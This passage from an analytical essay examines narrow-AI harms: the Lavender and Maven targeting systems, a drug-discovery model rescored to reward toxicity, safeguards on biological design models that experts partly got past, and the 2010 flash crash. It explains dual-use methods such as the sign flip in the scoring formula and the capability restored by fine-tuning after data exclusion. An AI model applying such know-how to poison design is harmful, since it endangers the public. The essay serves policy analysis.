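B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. One officer said the army accepted the deaths of up to 20 civilians for each junior militant, while another put the limit at 15. B. recalled that the limit later fell to five and then rose again. The officers said the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders.

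In its reply, published in full by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It said its rules require analysts to verify every target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

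The IDF (2025) gave more detail in response to a New York Times investigation. It denied that commanders had general authority to endanger up to 20 civilians per strike, and said it never authorised an attack aimed only at one commander when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. Three officers had told the newspaper that some units treated a listing on Lavender as confirmation that someone was a militant. The IDF said that it knew of no such cases and that they would have breached its protocols. It also noted that the newspaper had interviewed more than a hundred people.

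The description of Lavender as a mere database is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said his staff ranked the results and set the threshold. He did not call it Lavender, so it could have been another tool. The military had also acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace" in an earlier statement, quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database.

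The two sides may disagree less about the limit of 20 than they appear to. The IDF says its rules can require a more senior officer's approval when the estimated civilian harm passes a certain level. A junior officer could easily have understood such a rule as permission for any strike below that level. The accounts would still conflict over whether anyone weighed each strike individually, and they contradict each other on the figure of 100.

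The officers' accounts are also not entirely consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the army reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. It is therefore unclear how many strikes followed from barely checked names. It is more plausible that some officers checked too little, since three of the newspaper's interviewees described something similar. The Jerusalem Post also reported that senior Israeli officers debated whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny.

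### What the score leaves out

As the officers describe it, Lavender estimates whether a man is a militant, not what would happen if a bomb hit his home. It would give roughly the same rating to two men with identical phone records, even if one lived alone and the other lived with six children. Lavender therefore fails the test for grasping consequences in the same way as the drone that looked for propane tanks.

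Many of Lavender's reported mistakes were failures at its own task of identifying militants. B. said that most of the mistakes occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person along with his family. Better data might have prevented these errors even if the software still had no grasp of consequences.

The military had separate software for one effect that the rating omits. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) describes four digital tools, including one that estimates how many civilians are in an area before an attack. In a separate Q&A, Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the four tools used faulty data and inexact approximations.

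Critics objected in particular to estimates based on how much of a neighbourhood had evacuated. If three quarters of the residents had left, such an estimate would count three people in a house of twelve, even if everyone there had stayed. The IDF called this criticism partial and flawed, saying that it also uses visual surveillance and careful timing when it can, but conceded that officers could not always do so in some phases of the war.

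Software that lowered a man's rating when children were at home would probably have saved few of them. According to the officers, the army knew that families were present and had decided how many deaths to accept. It preferred to attack men at home because they were easier to find there. It also used unguided bombs on junior militants to save expensive ones, although the military says that most of its munitions were precision-guided. These human choices explain most of the reported bystander deaths.

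The software's main effect was to let the army target far more people. In earlier wars the army had targeted a few dozen senior commanders in this way, and identifying and locating each one took a lot of work. B. said that the army did not know who most junior militants were before Lavender identified them. An army with the same intentions but without the software would have had a much shorter list.

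### The person who approves

In this arrangement, only the approving officer could understand what a strike would do, but that takes time. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours. If officers examined every name properly, the system would lose much of its speed.

Automation bias can weaken the check even when there is enough time. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students performed a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that monitored the gauges. The aid was usually right, but it occasionally missed an event or recommended the wrong action. Students with the aid caught only about 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it. Those with the aid also often followed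 its wrong recommendations, even though gauges they knew to be reliable showed otherwise.

The students in the simulator had the correct information in front of them, although they were not officers at war and no lives depended on their answers. An officer who listens to a voice for a few seconds does not have that information, so a wrong recommendation would be even harder to catch.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, by Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), warns that such trust makes failures harder to detect in unfamiliar conditions. They want stricter oversight of AI that applies lethal force and of AI that only advises on it, which would cover a system like Lavender.

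Automation bias explains only part of what the officers described, because they knew Lavender was wrong roughly 10% of the time. One of them said it was not worth an officer's time to verify a junior militant. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Training officers to be more sceptical would do little to change this, because the people in charge had chosen to accept the errors.

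### The case for targeting software

Analysts who work without such software also make fatal mistakes. The IDF argues that its tools reduce errors by giving analysts more relevant and up-to-date information. The British defence institute RUSI agrees that this is possible in theory. Its paper *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* explains that machine learning could combine intelligence into a more rigorous picture of a target, but reports no sign of a process for correcting the model during use.

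B. defended the software by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This is a serious argument, since grief and anger can distort judgement about whom to kill. But the software removes anger only from the ranking of names. People still set the threshold and decide how many civilian deaths they will accept, and several officers said that a wish for revenge influenced those decisions.

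Software can also leave records that let an investigator trace a mistake to its source, if the army stores the data behind each rating, the threshold on the day and the time an officer spent before approving. The reported check of several hundred names shows that an army can measure such a system's error rate, which is much harder to do for the hunches of individual analysts. This only helps if somebody examines the records and acts on the results, and in this case the army reportedly measured the errors and then stopped checking most of the names.

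### Maven in Syria, Somalia and Iran

The main American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines images, radar data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to detect people and vehicles in drone footage.

An early case shows how a correct detection can lead to a wrongful death. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes a night raid by American forces in 2019 on the compound of the Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three people inside died, and the third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

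The US military rejected the survivor's claim. If his account is right, the software did what its developers built it to do. It could not represent who was in the vehicle or what a detection would lead to during a raid. The commander could have waited for better information, but without the software he might never have known the vehicle was there.

Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017. This counts against the claim that Maven makes strikes more precise, but it does not show that Maven caused more deaths, because the number of strikes that used its algorithms is still classified.

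The United States used such software on a much larger scale in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the later total at 13,500 strikes, almost all supported by Maven. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always decide what to shoot.

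On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Experts commissioned by the United Nations' human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in this strike and one other (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026).

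The role of AI at Minab is uncertain. O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own findings. Maven supported that day's bombardment, but that does not prove it recommended the school as a target. If the intelligence was out of date, careful people could have made the same mistake without AI. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error. He added that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

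Targeting software's task does not include judging whether destroying the targets will win a war, so that judgment falls to the people who use it. In this war, Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies AI in war, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

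### How targeting capability spreads

States can buy this software. NATO acquired a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in 2025. Others build their own. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Lavender and Maven as deployed, and ChatBIT, a Chinese military language model, as demonstrated. A buyer also needs data about the people it wants to target. Lavender depended on years of surveillance of one population, so a copy would be of little use to a state without comparable data.

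Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that general AI models could supply some of that data. Companies train these models on personal information collected from the internet or bought from data brokers. Details that help target advertisements can also help an army or police force identify people. An adversary can use a commercial model to draw conclusions about a population, and can sometimes extract the training data by studying the model's answers. Keeping the model's weights private does not prevent this, and methods for removing a person's data from a trained model have proved unreliable.

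Khlaaf and colleagues contend that policymakers have neglected this route because they focus on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Surveillance and targeting systems are already in use. Khlaaf and colleagues propose keeping personal data out of the training of commercial models and separating military systems from those models. They also point out that rules based on computing power miss narrow models built for a specific military task, which they may perform more effectively.

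The criticism that targeting has been neglected is fair, but the evidence for proliferation through personal data is weaker. Khlaaf and colleagues note that Lavender and Gospel are not general models. Most of their military examples of general models are proposals and sales pitches, such as a suggestion to use an image generator to train the Pentagon's systems to recognise targets. Fragments of old training data also would not reveal a person's current location, as "Where's Daddy?" reportedly did.

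A general model seems more useful for analysis than as a source of intelligence. It can read intercepted messages, connect names and draft a case for an attack if the state already has the messages. Commercial models had entered the US military by 2026. WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says* describes a Pentagon memo of 6 March that ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from military systems within 180 days. The memo does not show that anyone used them to choose targets. But for a government that already monitors its population's phones, a shortage of analysts was one of the few remaining obstacles to making a list like Lavender's, and a general model could remove it.

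## Chemistry and biology models that can design harmful agents

Drug-discovery software scores molecules much as targeting software scores people. In both cases, users decide what a high score means. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published an experiment showing that a user can turn a search for medicines into a search for poisons by changing very little.

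Urbina and Ekins worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. A Swiss government laboratory, which hosts a regular conference on new technology and weapons treaties, had asked the company to discuss how someone could misuse AI for drug discovery. The researchers admitted that they had never thought about this before.

The company's software generates candidate molecules and steers towards those with good scores. It normally rewards a molecule for its predicted effect on a disease and penalises it for predicted toxicity. For the conference, the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold in less than six hours on the company's own server. Some were known chemical weapons, although the training data did not include them. Many others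 were new, and the software predicted that they would be more toxic than the known ones.

### Why a change of sign was enough

To the software, toxicity was a number in a formula. In simplified form, the original score of a molecule m was

score(m) = activity(m) − w × toxicity(m)

where w is a positive weight that the developers choose. The experiment in effect replaced the minus with a plus. Suppose that w is 1 and that the software makes these invented predictions for two molecules:

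| Molecule | Predicted activity | Predicted toxicity | Score with a penalty | Score with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.6 |

The software ranks molecule A above molecule B when the penalty applies, but replacing the penalty with the reward reverses that order without changing its predictions. The part that generates molecules needs no change either, because it already moves towards higher-scoring molecules.

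The robotic mower ignored hedgehogs because its objective left them out, but the chemistry model's objective included toxicity, which made misuse easier. Better toxicity predictions help chemists avoid poisons, but they also help poisoners find them. Including a consequence in the objective therefore protects people only if the person running the software wants to avoid that consequence.

The software still fails the test for grasping consequences, because it represented nothing beyond its task, which included toxicity. It would produce the same list for a hospital as for a terrorist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) similarly says that biological models "represent no notion of intent and cannot refuse a request". Chatbot developers, by contrast, train their models to decline dangerous requests.

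An AI system's refusal to help is a real barrier, though users sometimes get around it. But a system could understand exactly what a poison does and help anyway, and that understanding would make it more useful to an attacker. If someone used a narrow model without this understanding to kill, most of the blame would lie with human intent. The model's lack of understanding would still matter because it removes one point at which the attempt might have stopped.

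### From a list of molecules to a weapon

The experiment produced only a list of molecules, and the researchers did not make any of them or check whether anyone could. The toxicity figures were predictions, and the new molecules were unlike those in the toxicity model's training data. Because of this distribution shift, the predictions may have been least reliable for the molecules rated most toxic. The reappearance of known weapons suggests that the scores had some basis, but it does not confirm the score of any new molecule. The experiment also did not address how an attacker would store a poison or expose people to it.

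The length of the list matters less than it seems, because known chemical weapons are already deadly enough for an attacker. Regulators might not have listed a new one, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not.

Ekins has since wondered whether the work should have appeared at all, and a slide in his talk reads, "should it have even happened?" The Swiss laboratory approved the article before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut details the researchers had left in. Publication brought invitations from the White House and bodies that oversee chemical weapons controls. Everyone else also learned from it that the idea works.

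Later research has concentrated on whether AI helps people with the steps after design. Most of it concerns biology and general models such as chatbots. Chan and colleagues review the main trials:

- OpenAI gave some of 100 participants access to GPT-4 and the rest only the internet. The model gave at most a mild improvement in the accuracy of their answers about creating biological threats, and the difference was not statistically significant.
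- RAND, an American research organisation, had teams plan biological attacks with and without a language model. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.
- A randomised trial gave novices models from mid-2025 and had them work in a real laboratory. Among 153 participants, those with AI were not significantly better at completing the tasks, although they made modest gains on intermediate steps.
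- In a 2026 study of work done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

Uplift is therefore large for some computer work and, so far, small for hands-on work. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and struggle to write it down. Chan and colleagues cite a dissenting analysis, which argues that experts exaggerate this barrier and that current models can already guide a user through demanding work. The trial results become outdated quickly, because the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those of mid-2025. A trial that finds no significant effect among 153 people also cannot rule out a small one.

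AI that automates laboratory work may add more to proliferation risk than AI that only gives advice. Chan and colleagues describe systems built on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and carried them out on robotic equipment, and a language model whose instructions a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. These systems needed well-equipped laboratories, so they currently help people who already have one. If such laboratories become common, the need for hands-on skill will protect the public less.

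*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 paper, rightly urges some caution here. It traces part of the policy interest in AI and biology to a flurry of media reports, many featuring executives and think-tank leaders. No published trial in the review by Chan and colleagues measures how much a narrow design tool, used without a chatbot, would help an attacker, so the size of that uplift is unknown.

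### Models of proteins and genomes

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain. Developers can train a protein language model by having it predict missing letters in millions of natural proteins. To do this well, the model has to learn what working chains have in common. Researchers can then use it to judge the effect of a mutation or propose a new protein. Genome models do the same with the letters of DNA.

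Chan and colleagues report that the model ESM3 designed a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Researchers used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked in the laboratory. Those viruses do not infect people, and later analysis found that the working designs stayed close to known sequences. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in tests.

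Harvard's Belfer Center considers the most immediate risk to be that language models and open biological tools lower the barriers to misuse. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the British AI policy research centre GovAI, raises the concern that some tools could also advance science and make deadlier attacks possible. This second risk would come mainly from the smaller number of people who are already skilled.

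Harm can also occur without malice. A model can improve one property of a protein or virus without keeping the others safe. Chan and colleagues warn that an automated laboratory pursuing a poorly specified goal could produce something hazardous without anyone intending it, though they know of no such incident. Such an accident would be the clearest case in biology of harm caused by a system's failure to grasp consequences, because a system that represented the hazard and responded to it would stop.

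GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers have focused on deliberate misuse and given accidents too little attention. AI is likely to lead more people to attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists and workers in poorly funded laboratories with weak safety procedures. Laboratory accidents are common and usually minor, while deliberate attacks are rare and potentially far worse, so it is hard to say which deserves more attention. But better containment and training would reduce accidents whether or not AI was involved, so they are worthwhile despite this uncertainty.

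### Who has the models, and what protects them

The research group Epoch AI built a database of 1,196 biological AI models released since September 2024. Universities made most of them, according to its *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small compared with chatbots. A protein model can be small because it has only one kind of data to learn.

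Academic norms explain much of the openness. Scientists share code and data so that others can check and extend their work, and many journals and funders require it. About 58% of the models come with the code needed to run them, 46% with their training data and 23% with their weights. Just 3.8% are available only through an online interface. About one in five is an adapted version of an existing model, so a capability can spread without anyone training a model from scratch.

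Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the models. The database includes leading chatbots, 95% of which have safeguards. Excluding these chatbots, the share falls to 1.4%, or fewer than 20 models. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards work.

A lack of safeguards is no problem in a model that can do little harm, such as many that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. The Global Risk Index, which RAND compiled with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is a better measure because it rates 57 leading tools by their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were rated red, the level of highest concern, and 15 amber. Chan and colleagues add that 61.5% of the red-rated tools were fully open, which would be eight of the 13. In the index, a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate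 with how accessible it was, so developers were not holding back the riskier tools.

Running a downloaded open model still takes computing equipment and technical skill, which limits who can misuse it. General AI is weakening this protection. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, reports that AI agents can already select and operate several biological tools. Someone who could not run a protein model alone may soon be able to ask an agent to do it.

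### Leaving out dangerous training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by filtering its training data. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and reported that the model performed poorly on human viruses. ESM3's developers also filtered the data for the version they released openly. This safeguard doesn't slow users down and needs no enforcement.

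However, anyone who has the weights can keep training the model. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained Evo 2 on some of the missing kind of data and restored a modest ability at one task involving virus variants. In other tests, ESM3 reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial information despite the filtering. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares have also worked on a method for locking weights against further training, but informed attackers recovered some of the capabilities it was meant to block.

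These studies show that exclusion is weak protection against experts. It may still stop casual users, and the ability researchers restored was modest. Exclusion also hinders legitimate science, because a model trained without data on human viruses is less useful for designing vaccines against them.

### Managed access

Alternatively, developers can decide who gets the model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, proposes four levels of risk. At each level it distinguishes between handing over the whole model and letting people query it through an online interface, where the developer keeps control and can watch for unusual use.

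| Risk level | Example | Who may have the whole model | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of many organisms, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
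| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project | The same, with a reason for access |

This scheme would require at least an identity check for access to Evo 2, whose weights anyone can now download. Similar restrictions already exist. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its structure-prediction model AlphaFold 3 online but gives the weights only to people with a non-commercial affiliation. A major database of influenza genomes requires users to register with an institutional email address.

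There is little direct evidence that managed access prevents misuse, partly because an attack that never happens leaves no record. The closest evidence is a set of expert predictions about language models in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The experts considered scenarios in which AI lets many non-experts do work that now requires specialists. They expected the risk of a human-caused epidemic to fall back almost to its original level if governments required both closed, well-guarded models and screening of DNA orders. These are informed guesses about the two measures combined, so they don't isolate the effect of closed weights.

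The objections are mostly practical. Someone has to pay for servers, lawyers and staff to check applicants, and a university group may lose the one person who ran the system. Checks based on reputation favour rich, established institutions over new ones, particularly new ones in poorer countries. One expert told Carter and Butchello that scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will make them a target for funding cuts. Online access partly answers the fairness objection because it helps researchers who lack the computers to run a model themselves.

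A more fundamental objection is that others may be able to build models similar to the restricted ones. Frontier Model Forum warns that general AI could increasingly help users to approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open software. Managed access would then only delay the spread of these capabilities, and the length of the delay would depend on whether the training data is public. This is a reason to restrict the rare models trained on new experiments with dangerous pathogens, which outsiders can't easily repeat. It is also better to decide on restrictions before release, because nobody can withdraw a model that others have already copied.

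### Screening DNA orders

Most designs are harmless until someone turns them into physical material. Laboratories commonly order custom DNA from companies, many of which check the customer and screen the order for known hazards. Researchers showed that some AI-redesigned proteins could escape this screening, reported the weakness confidentially, and helped bring about updates that substantially improved detection.

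*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026) reports a follow-up test of four updated screening programs that gives some reason for confidence. Two detected hazardous designs robustly without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The paper also calls for new approaches, because design tools will keep advancing.

Unlike the other two safeguards, screening works on a design from any source, including an open model that its developer can no longer control. Google DeepMind is trying to strengthen screening with hidden marks in AI-generated proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept. These marks could help a supplier recognise designs from cooperating developers, but an attacker would presumably choose a tool that doesn't add them.

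Screening is weak for legal reasons as much as technical ones. Chan and colleagues note that no binding regime verifies that suppliers screen orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) describes growing support in the United States, from both parties and from industry, for making the voluntary practice a legal requirement, but names congressional gridlock as an obstacle. If the United States required all suppliers who sell there to screen orders, foreign suppliers would have a commercial reason to do so. Even perfect DNA screening would do nothing about the molecules in Urbina's experiment, because a chemist would make them without ordering any DNA.

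### Compute thresholds

Regulators who want to know which models deserve attention need a way to pick them out. One method is to count the arithmetic operations used in training, since developers can estimate this number before they start. For many language models, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set two computing thresholds for reporting AI models. Developers had to report to the government any general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because a biological model can be powerful in its own field while using far less computing power than a chatbot.

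Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. By the formula, its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 20 times the biological threshold and a fiftieth of the general one. A model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion units of data would need only 6 × 10²⁰ operations and would fall below both thresholds, even if it specialised in dangerous viruses.

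The main objection to compute thresholds for narrow AI is that computing power may be a poor guide to a model's risk. The thresholds work tolerably for chatbots, where more computing power has reliably brought more ability. GovAI considers it an open question whether the same is true of biological tools, and Epoch AI thinks their progress depends more on the amount and quality of data. Adapting an existing model also takes little extra computing power. Under Carter and Butchello's proposed scheme, a small model trained on new pathogen experiments would be at the highest risk level, but a compute threshold would be more likely to catch a broad model like Evo 2.

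On 20 January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out, President Trump revoked the order that set the lower threshold, leaving little time to test it. The replacement order set no threshold for biological models. Federal policy has since focused on laboratories and suppliers. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. In July 2026 a new policy barred federal funding for certain dangerous experiments with pathogens and set up oversight of other biological research. Funding rules do little to restrain someone who runs a downloaded model without a grant.

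The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A tool that only designs proteins is usually not covered, because the rules apply to general-purpose AI. Export law may restrict the transfer of some software abroad, but it was not designed for university downloads.

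*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), a RAND report, proposes an "if-then" framework that links specific dangerous abilities of biological tools to policy responses. It finds that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to advances in this way. The framework suits narrow AI better than a compute threshold does, because it is based on what a tool can do. But it depends on measuring those abilities, and Chan and colleagues warn that a model can do well on some biological tests by exploiting simple statistical patterns. Epoch AI found that developers had reported any risk-related evaluation for only 2.3% of the models in its database, so a regulator adopting the framework today would have almost no results to apply it to.

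## Trading algorithms in the 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital loss

An automated laboratory that makes something hazardous by accident is still hypothetical, but automated trading programs have already caused large accidents. Exchanges keep records detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct these accidents almost second by second. On 6 May 2010, in the flash crash that Bundy mentioned, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software function it had stopped using nine years earlier.

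The two programs in these cases followed rules that programmers had written and did not learn from data. They count as narrow AI only under a broad definition, but their simplicity makes it easier to see what went wrong.

### The sell order of 6 May 2010

The main account of the flash crash is a joint report by the staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the report.

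Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. Much of the trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. the fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

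High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold each position briefly, probably bought many of the first contracts. Together, these firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts. From 2:41 through 2:44 they sold about 2,000, while the E-mini fell by roughly 3%. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

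High-frequency traders then began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%, and unfilled buy orders dropped to less than 1% of their morning level.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Some buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise. Waddell & Reed's program had been selling as the price fell, and it kept selling during the recovery until about 2:51.

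Many individual shares had yet to reach their lowest point. The sudden drop had triggered automatic pauses in many firms' trading systems, and a significant number of firms then stayed out of the market. The only bids left for some sell orders were stub quotes, placeholder prices that dealers set far from the real price because they must always quote something. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

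### How selling sped up selling

The program's own sales added to the volume that set its pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other traders' ordinary business comes to 20,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute. Then

volume this minute = 20,000 + k × 9% of last minute's volume

If the volume was 20,000 before the program started, its sales develop as follows:

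| Minute | Contracts sold if each changes hands once (k = 1) | Contracts sold if each changes hands ten times (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 3,420 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 4,878 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 6,190 |

The program's selling pace levels off almost at once if each contract goes straight to a buyer who keeps it. When intermediaries pass each contract on about ten times, the pace more than triples in four minutes and, with a large enough order, would approach 18,000 contracts a minute. Above about 11 trades per contract, the formula puts no limit on the pace.

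Tying sales to volume makes sense on a calm day, when heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. On 6 May, much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts among themselves, so it no longer measured how much the market could absorb, which is an example of distribution shift in a hand-written rule.

Waddell & Reed had carried out a sale at least as large within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes. The market was calmer during the earlier sale, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. But it is unusually good evidence that a system can add harm when it doesn't take account of an effect, because the same company had much the same aim both times.

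### The dispute over the cause

The exchange and the seller both rejected the blame. CME Group (2010), which runs the E-mini market, said the order made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it ran. Waddell & Reed, the seller, said in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that the market normally absorbs such trades easily.

The 9% figure is a poor defence because the program was designed to stay near that share however volatile trading became. Net sales are a better measure. From 2:32 to 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. Waddell & Reed's program sold about 35,000 in the same period, more than that difference.

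High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined trading records for every E-mini account on 6 May and the three days before it. On those earlier days, an average of 15 high-frequency accounts made up about 34% of the volume. The paper found that the second-by-second relationship between changes in these firms' holdings and changes in the price stayed essentially the same as prices fell. The firms never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000.

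The paper found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour during the crash, but their usual practice of selling quickly to keep holdings small, which was harmless on most days, made the crash worse. The paper isn't independent support for the regulators' account, because its authors had worked for the CFTC and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis.

In 2015 the American authorities also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He had been spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them, creating a false impression of supply or demand. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept several very large sell orders priced just too high for buyers to accept and changed them more than 81,000 times on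 the day of the crash. Together they made up 20 to 29% of the sell orders waiting in the market.

Sarao pleaded guilty, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of more time in prison, partly because he had helped the government with other cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

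Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders, but not causing the crash. His program's orders were gone by 2:40 p.m. in New York, a minute before the steepest fall began. In another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested whether imbalances as far from the current price as Sarao's affect later prices, and found little or no relationship. They considered it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and judged the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data. They could not rule out that another program was monitoring for such imbalances.

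Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in a large index fund were reaching the market late. The delay grew as the crash began. Prices recovered soon after the delay reached 90 seconds and the trades started to carry a "delayed" label. Stale prices may have frightened traders away, or the rush of trading may have slowed the reports. The regulators did not think delays were the main cause.

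The regulators' explanation of the flash crash remains the most convincing. A large sell order entered a thin market, and the algorithm executing it kept selling regardless of price. Sarao intended to profit from small price movements, not to crash the market, so the harm came mainly from trading systems that did not model their combined effect.

### Many similar programs in one market

A drone or a protein model becomes more dangerous when a hostile person obtains it, but the flash crash did not require a hostile person to obtain a trading algorithm. Firms had independently built similar programs because they faced the same market and wanted the same profits. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* explains that the firms trading against Waddell & Reed's order generally used similar algorithms, so their behaviour became correlated and pushed prices in the same direction.

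The number of holders is therefore a poor measure of this kind of risk, which also depends on how similarly they trade. Fifteen accounts with similar habits made up a third of the E-mini market. Even a thousand firms might have steadied it if their strategies had differed.

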